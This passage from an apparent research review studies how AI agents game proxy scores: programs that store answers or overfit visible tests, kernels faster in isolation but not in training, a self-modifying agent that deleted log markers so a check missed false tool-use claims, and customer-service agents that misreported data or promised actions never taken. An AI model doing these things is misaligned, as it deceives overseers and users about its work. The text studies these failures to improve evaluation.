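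Their explanation is that the number of possible interactions between parts of a program grows much faster than the number of features, so a test suite with one test per feature covers a shrinking share of what can go wrong. This is plausible, but length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$), and the 27-point slope describes the worst runs, not typical ones.

The typical gap stayed above zero even when the agents had more time to search, and in several settings the largest gaps grew in the later steps. The effect of the search method varied by agent. Always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap for one agent, but a smaller gap than tree search for another.

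#### Is every gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues seem to define reward hacking too broadly when they count the whole gap as reward hacking. They inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits, but many programs whose features failed to work together or that mishandled unusual cases. An agent that genuinely tries to build a database but lacks the skill to connect its parts will also have a large gap. Lack of skill would also help explain why gaps are larger for weaker models and longer tasks.

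The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Claude built that compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite, so nobody had optimised it for SpecBench's visible tests. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs, which its original test suite did not include. Zhao and colleagues see this as reward hacking of the original suite, but it could equally be an ordinary oversight in testing.

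The cause may matter little to a developer choosing between versions, since a high visible score overstates the program's quality either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because more instruction or a stronger model may help an agent that lacks skill, while stored answers require a check that the agent cannot see.

### Faster code that does not speed up the system

An appendix to SpecBench reports an earlier experiment by the same team, with higher rates of failure. Agents based on three frontier models tried to improve code over 100 steps. On 43 tasks from KernelBench, they sped up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy was the kernel's speed by itself, and the real test was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. On ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, the proxy was the score on a few public cases, and the real test was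 the score on the full private set.

The proxy improved without any real improvement in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs. These rates are the team's own results, not official benchmark figures. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after ten search steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

The KernelBench rate probably includes some honest work. If a kernel takes up a share $a$ of the training time and becomes $k$ times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

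$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}.$$

If a kernel uses 2% of the time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1.007, a gain of 0.7%. Measurement noise could easily hide such a gain, and the experiment would then count the run as reward hacking. But the experiment also counted kernels that fail when the agent's code becomes part of a real model, and noise does not explain those failures.

### A search in which reward hacking fell

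Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, report a search that went the other way. They work at Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent whose own job is to improve code. It has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the research agent receives a task and a fixed budget. It tries many solutions, sees a public score for each and submits one.
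2. The system grades the submitted solution on private data that the research agent never sees, and averages these grades over all tasks.
3. In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades and rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade rises.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The accepted rewrites raised the private grade from 0.703 to 0.778, while the models stayed the same.

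Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on 38 pairs of a kernel and a model to train, none of which the search had used. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that gain during training or crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for the one from step 47 and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. These rates are not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier experiment because the definition and the tasks differ.

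The fall is from 21 to 12 cases out of 38. If the cases were independent, this difference would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but far from certain. The last step, from 39% to 32%, is a difference of only three cases.

#### What the selection rule may explain

The public score guided the research agent, but the system selected rewrites by their private grade. A scaffold that became better at exploiting public scores therefore gained nothing unless its solutions also did better on the private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The system might have kept some of them if it had selected by public score.

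This is a good explanation, but the experiment does not prove it. Proving it would take a second search, identical except that it selected by public score. Other changes to the agent could also explain the fall. The final agent's prompts remind it that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable, which could reduce reward hacking by itself. It also explores more varied approaches than the first agent did. Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites caused the fall.

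The final agent had a rule meant to stop it from submitting a solution with a lucky high score, by penalising solutions far from the median of the best ones. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent submitted, so a rewrite that appears to protect against over-optimisation may have no effect.

The private grade is itself a score that the outer loop tries to raise, so it can be over-optimised in turn. Four outside benchmarks provide a check on this:

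| Agent | Private grade | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.703 | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Step 47 | – | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 (final) | 0.778 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |

The final agent beat the first on all four benchmarks, so most of the progress was real. After step 47 the private grade kept rising, which the acceptance rule guarantees, but only the ALE-Bench score improved by more than the noise. This may be an early sign of the flat stage of over-optimisation, but it is not evidence of harm.

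A developer with only unlabeled traces cannot copy this rule, since the private data come with a trusted way to score solutions. The nearest equivalent is to improve the agent using one proxy and select changes using another that relies on different evidence. For the airline's refund agent, a search could use an LLM judge's comments to suggest prompt edits, then keep an edit only if a script finds the right refund in the ledger more often. A wrong reading of the fee rule could still make both proxies wrong, but a confident closing message would mislead only the judge.

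### When the agent can change the evidence

The scaffold helps produce the trace, so a change to the scaffold can raise a trace-based score without improving the agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rewrites its own code. In one experiment, its developers wanted to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they scored versions with an automatic check for certain markers in the log. One version removed the markers, so the check found no false claims even though the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

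The edit raised the false-positive rate $f$ by deleting evidence of failure. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a search keeps any edit that raises the score.

Access to the scorer can also lead to a useful change. In the AIDE² search, one task's private scoring script failed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent contained a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues call the patch a repair, which seems fair. But it may also have raised the agent's private grade, and an agent that can repair its scorer can presumably damage it too. The developer could not tell from the grade alone whether the agent had repaired the scorer or damaged it.

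After an exploit is discovered, the developer still has to decide how to count it. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, faced this problem in its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

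More runs would not narrow that range, because it comes from a choice about what counts as success. If one scaffold produces more cheating runs than another, which one a developer prefers may also depend on whether those runs count as successes or failures.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Scoring the winning candidate again on fresh tasks removes the effect of lucky selection from its score, but doesn't correct a fault in the scorer. Fresh tasks also reveal whether a candidate has stored answers, provided the new tests have trusted expected results.

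A hidden check is better at catching exploits, but only if it differs from the visible one in a relevant way. The hidden tests in SpecBench exposed the separate database features because they used those features together. More hidden tests of single features would have missed the fault. The check also has to stay hidden. In Smith's study, a temporary leak let two agents read the leaderboard and submit copies of a winning program, and Smith discarded every run from the affected period. Even without a leak, a check loses some of its value each time it is used to choose between versions, so the final comparison needs a check that the search has not used.

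Making the hidden tests visible does not reliably narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, though this task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, but they may do little if the work is too hard for it.

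#### Stopping early

Early stopping helps when a proxy works for ordinary scores but fails at extreme ones. In the DNA run that collapsed, the mid-run program beat the final one by 0.145 on the full benchmark. In the same study's evolutionary searches, programs from the middle of the runs did well, but final programs with proxy scores near 1 scored only 0.58 to 0.60 on the full benchmark or returned no usable pattern.

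It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy doesn't show when the peak has passed. Stopping too soon can also miss improvements, as AIDE² accepted its last one at step 85 of 100. Scores from a set of single attempts can provide a rough warning without labels. In the DNA study, the best of about 200 single attempts scored 0.869 on the proxy, so a score near 1 was far outside the normal range. A real breakthrough would look the same, so such a score is only a reason to examine the program before trusting it.

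#### Reading the winner

Examining the winner takes much less work than reading every candidate. A programmer who opened the "compiler" with stored answers would soon see that it was a long table with no code for compiling programs. Comparing the old and new code would reveal the missing log markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Faults like those in the database are harder to spot, because each part looks sensible. Srikanth and colleagues say that the agents they discovered are complex and that it is unclear which components matter, so reading the code may not be enough to judge a large scaffold.

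Having a model look for signs of reward hacking has produced mixed results. In the earlier experiment from the SpecBench team, the agent sometimes paused to review its search history for such signs. When it did so after every improvement in the proxy, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviewing at random, with a 15% chance after each step, lowered the KernelBench rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% did not lower it. There is no obvious reason why 15% would work when 10% and 20% did not, so some of these differences may be noise.

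If the search subtracts points for every trace a reviewer finds suspicious, the review becomes part of the proxy, and versions whose exploits look innocent gain an advantage. A developer can limit this by reading the winner's traces after the search has ended and using the review only to accept or reject the winner. Restarting the search after a rejection loses some of this protection, because repeated rejections also select for versions that pass the review.

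## How can a small number of labels check a proxy?

If an expert labels a few hundred runs, the developer can use the labels to measure the proxy's errors, correct the score, and check whether a change to the scaffold has altered the error rates.

### Correcting the score

The developer draws runs of one agent at random, has an expert label them, and compares the labels with the proxy's verdicts. The share of labeled successes that the proxy passed estimates $s$, and the share of labeled failures that it passed estimates $f$. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 sorted pairs of items from scientific reviews into similar and not similar. It correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the 94 other pairs similar, so $s$ was about 0.87 and $f$ about 0.03.

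Solving the earlier formula for the apparent success rate, $q = f + (s-f)\,p$, for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

It repairs the example of agents A and B, in which the worse agent scored 0.68 and the better one 0.60. With each agent's own error rates,

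$$p_A = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.50, \qquad p_B = \frac{0.68 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.50} = 0.45.$$

If the developer had labeled only A's runs and used A's rates for both agents, B's corrected rate would have been $(0.68 - 0.30)/0.60$, or 0.63.

Correcting both scores with the same error rates can never reverse a wrong ranking. The constant $f$ cancels when one corrected score is subtracted from the other, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by $s - f$, which is larger but has the same sign. Here B's false lead grows from 8 points to 13. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma 3 was the better model but wrongly trailed by 12.7 points before such a correction and by 33.0 after it.

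Fiedler's mathematics questions show that a quick check for equal error rates may not be enough. The two models were almost tied, and their difference in $s - f$ was not statistically significant for either judge. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. Every new scaffold therefore needs labels on its own runs.

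### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

With $n$ unlabeled runs, $m_1$ labeled successes and $m_0$ labeled failures, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

More unlabeled runs shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the labels, and the factor in front magnifies all three as $s$ approaches $f$. If $s - f$ falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the same small error in a measured rate changes the result by six times as much. When $s = f$, the proxy is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

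For Gemma 3 in biology, Mistral Large's $s - f$ was only 0.09. When Fiedler corrected each model with its own error rates, the interval for the gap ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The correction removed the false confidence in the wrong model, but the interval is too wide to help choose between the two.

The formula can also produce impossible results when there are very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct a judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the paper had only three labels for estimating one of the two error rates, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

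A developer with labels could also ignore the proxy and estimate the success rate as the share of labeled runs that succeeded. This is often better than the correction, because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure the proxy's errors, not to estimate the success rate directly. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. By Lee and colleagues' analysis, the correction then beats the labels alone only if $s - f$ is above about 0.71, which means the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbots met their condition for the correction to be better, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

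### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids this waste. It averages the proxy over all $N$ runs, then adds the average error measured on the $m$ labeled ones:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\,(U_j - S_j)$$

Here $S$ is the proxy's verdict and $U$ the gold label, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose the proxy passes 6,000 of agent A's 10,000 runs and an expert labels 100 of them at random. The agent's true success rate is 0.50, but by luck the sample contains 56 successes. The proxy passes 50 of the 56 successes and 13 of the 44 failures, 63 runs in all. Its average error is $(56 - 63)/100 = -0.07$, so the corrected estimate is $0.60 - 0.07 = 0.53$. The labels alone would have given 0.56. The corrected estimate is closer to the truth because it takes into account that the proxy passed 63% of the sample but only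 60% of all runs, which suggests that the sample was unusually good.

A bad proxy can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the proxy a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{U}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{all}} - \bar{S}_{\text{labeled}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the estimate from the labels alone. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that minimizes variance, and this value is close to zero when $s - f$ is close to zero. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for pass-or-fail verdicts.

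The table applies the formulas to agents A and B, with 200 randomly chosen runs labeled for each. It assumes there are so many unlabeled runs that only the labeled sample contributes uncertainty. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | Agent A ($s - f = 0.6$) | Agent B ($s - f = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±8.9 | ±14.6 |
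| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 | ±7.2 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.5 | ±6.2 |

With unlimited proxy verdicts, 200 labels are as informative as 320 labels without the proxy for agent A, and about 245 for agent B. The proxy helps only modestly, because having the usual 80% chance of telling the two agents apart would still take about 1,125 labels on each, compared with 1,560 without it.

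A few hundred labels are much better at exposing a faulty proxy. In 200 random runs of each agent, A will fail about 100 times and B about 110. The proxy passes 30% of A's failures and 50% of B's, a difference of about three standard errors, which the developer would have a good chance of detecting. That difference is reason enough not to trust B's higher proxy score, even though the labels cannot yet establish which agent is better.

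Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled runs to resemble the unlabeled ones. Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the labels come from runs with a different success rate, even when $s$ and $f$ are the same. If 80% of the labeled runs had succeeded, the proxy in the example would on average have scored them 2 percentage points too low, and the method would wrongly raise agent A's estimate from 0.60 to 0.62. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 0.50. It is therefore the safer choice when the labeled set has been deliberately balanced, provided that the error rates are the same in both sets.

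Even with suitable labels, no formula can fully correct for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ ranked the better model first but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8.

### Letting a judge decide some of the runs

The methods described so far estimate an average. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to decide which individual verdicts a judge can make without human review. The judge scores how likely each run is to have succeeded. Runs that score below a low threshold automatically count as failures, runs that score above a high threshold automatically count as successes, and a person reviews the rest.

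The two thresholds have separate guarantees. With an error budget of 10%, the developer should be able to say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the automatically rejected runs had succeeded. The budget applies to the rejected runs as a group, so any particular rejection may have less than a 90% chance of being right.

#### Why the method resamples tasks

Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so eight failed runs on one impossible booking provide little more information than one. One of Gan and colleagues' collections had 520 runs on only 13 command-line tasks, and they calculated that these runs carried about as much information as 30 independent ones.

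Their method therefore draws tasks at random, with replacement, and includes every run of each one. It computes the judge's error on this sample and repeats the procedure many times, which shows how much the error could vary with a different set of tasks. It tests 40 thresholds this way and keeps the one that decides the most runs while the judge's error stays within the budget in nearly all samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also resamples 82 papers instead of the 65,704 pairs drawn from them.

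The standard method treats runs as independent, which can make a judge look safer than it is. On simple web tasks with eight attempts each, the method accepted a threshold that covered 98% of the runs with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues resampled the tasks, the error exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, although this was supposed to happen in at most 5%. The method clearly failed only on this collection and held up in their simulations, so the evidence shows a risk more than a general rule.

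#### Results on real traces

Gan and colleagues trained a judge with 4 billion parameters and compared it with larger models. The table shows the share of runs each judge could reject automatically with a 10% error budget.

| Judge | Web tasks, labeled by experts | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 4B judge | 58.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7% | 0% |

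On tasks not used to set the threshold, 2.7% of the small judge's rejections were wrong for web tasks and 1.2% for customer service tasks, well within the budget. The method approved no threshold for a collection of code repairs, where hidden tests that were not in the traces decided the outcome.

Almost all the automatic verdicts were rejections. With a 10% budget, the method could not approve automatic verdicts of success on any of the seven collections. Even with a 20% budget, it could do so only in customer service, for 27% of the runs. An airline could use such a judge to find some failed refunds without human review, but could not yet rely on it to close successful cases.

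Even a certified error rate may be too large for comparing scaffolds. If 10% of the rejections were wrong and rejections made up 58.5% of the runs, the measured success rate would be almost 6 points too low, which is more than the true gap between A and B. The measured errors would lower it by 1.6 points on the web and 0.4 in customer service. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble those used to set the threshold, but a new scaffold may produce different runs.

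Gan and colleagues also used the certified rejections as pseudo-labels to train the judge further. At most 4.1% of these labels were wrong in any round, but a second round on the web tasks cut the share of runs that the judge could reject from 58.5% to 46.5%. They attribute this drop to the pseudo-labels being unrepresentative, because all were failures and most were obvious ones.

### Where to spend the labels

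Random samples are best for estimating error rates, but they are a slow way to find a proxy's faults. About 27 of 100 random runs of agent B are failures that the proxy passed, compared with about 40 of 100 runs drawn only from those it passed. To find out how the proxy goes wrong, the developer should label passes, especially the highest-scoring runs of a scaffold that won a search. Runs on which two proxies disagree are also worth labeling. If an LLM judge passes a refund and a script that reads the ledger fails it, at least one of them is wrong. However, labeling only disagreements would miss the errors that both proxies share.

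Labels chosen this way can't go straight into the formulas. If the expert labels only runs that the proxy passed, every labeled failure is a wrong pass, so $f$ appears to be 100%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume that earlier results do not influence which cases people label, though newer variants relax this. The simplest solution is to keep two sets of labels, a random one for estimation and a targeted one for finding faults.

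#### Choosing tasks instead of runs

Three papers from 2026 study which tasks to run when a whole benchmark is too expensive. All three use official graders, and the goal is to save computing, but the findings also matter to a developer who has to pay an expert to grade each result.

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks. For estimating the success rate from a fifth of the tasks, the most accurate method on five of the benchmarks was to group tasks by a category such as type or code repository and take one from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this method's estimate from 100 of the 500 tasks was within 0.8 points of the full result. A random sample of 100 would have a standard error of about 4 points, but one good result doesn't show that the method is always this accurate.

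Finding failures required a different method. A language model rated the tasks for difficulty, and the agent ran the ones rated hardest. It failed on 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Estimating the agent's success rate from these hard tasks would give 47% instead of about 73%.

*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses old traces to choose which tasks to run. The method groups tasks by whether earlier runs passed, then picks those whose traces are most typical of each group. Running 10% of the tasks cut token use by about 90% and kept the median error below 5%. On average, this was only 3% to 11% more accurate than random choice within the same groups. The main benefit was avoiding unlucky samples, the worst of which had an error of 35%. A 5% error is still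 as large as many of the improvements developers hope to detect, and the method requires graded results from earlier runs.

Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026), in *Task-CoEvolve*, choose new tasks at every step of a scaffold search. A task that every candidate solves, or that none does, cannot separate them, so the method favours tasks on which earlier candidates had mixed results. It then corrects for this uneven choice. One version starts from each task's past success rate $\bar{p}_t$ and adds the weighted surprises:

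$$\hat{S}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \bar{p}_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in \text{sample}} \frac{x_t(h) - \bar{p}_t}{\pi_t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $x_t(h)$ is the new scaffold's result on task $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the chance that the method selected that task. A selected task that had a one-in-five chance of being selected counts five times. The formula has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, with past results in place of the proxy.

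On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the search used a fifth of the usual evaluations and found a scaffold that solved 61.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. A search that ran every task each time reached 62.9%, and one that used random subsets reached 59.6%. These differences amount to one or two of the 89 tasks, and the search had used those same tasks. The evidence from text classification is stronger because it comes from held-out examples and three repeated searches. There, the method averaged 49.3% and the full search averaged 48.6%.

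### What is a label worth?

All these corrections move the proxy towards the labels. If the labels leave out part of what the developer cares about, even a perfect correction gives the wrong success rate. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for this problem in τ-bench, whose grader mainly checks the final database. They ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then acted as a judge, with access to the company's policy, the task's expected solution and the whole trace. It checked six things:

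- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions.

Each of the six checks gave 0 or 1, and Cao and colleagues multiplied the grader's result by all of them, so a single violation turned a success into a failure. They call a run a "corrupt success" if it passed the grader but failed a check.

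| Domain and agent | Passed by the grader | Also passed all six checks | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral Large 3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, the extra checks reverse the order of Kimi and Mistral. A developer who had corrected a proxy perfectly against the official grades would have chosen Mistral, which often invented or misreported data.

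These rates depend on an LLM judge, so Cao and colleagues checked it by hand. They confirmed 89.3% of 150 randomly chosen findings, then read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. The remaining cases included harmless differences in wording, such as "forfeited" for "non-refundable". This is good evidence that most reported violations were real, but it does not show how many violations the judge missed.

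The severity of the violations is less clear, because the calculation counts an imprecise statement about the policy the same as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. An airline might reasonably accept some of these runs, but it would be harder to defend accepting those in which GPT-5 promised the customer an action and never carried it out.

Reading the runs also exposed faults in the benchmark. Some tasks left out legitimate solutions. In others, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action. Some of these runs passed by accident. Official grades can also be too strict, as when the rule-based graders for web agents rejected correct answers.

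Developers can make labels more useful by recording the outcome and the procedure separately. For a refund, the expert notes whether the ledger shows the right amount and whether the agent was allowed to pay it, and the developer can decide later how much each violation matters. The expert should also label the run before seeing the proxy's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's answer, which may have biased the human labels toward that answer and made the judge look more accurate than it was.
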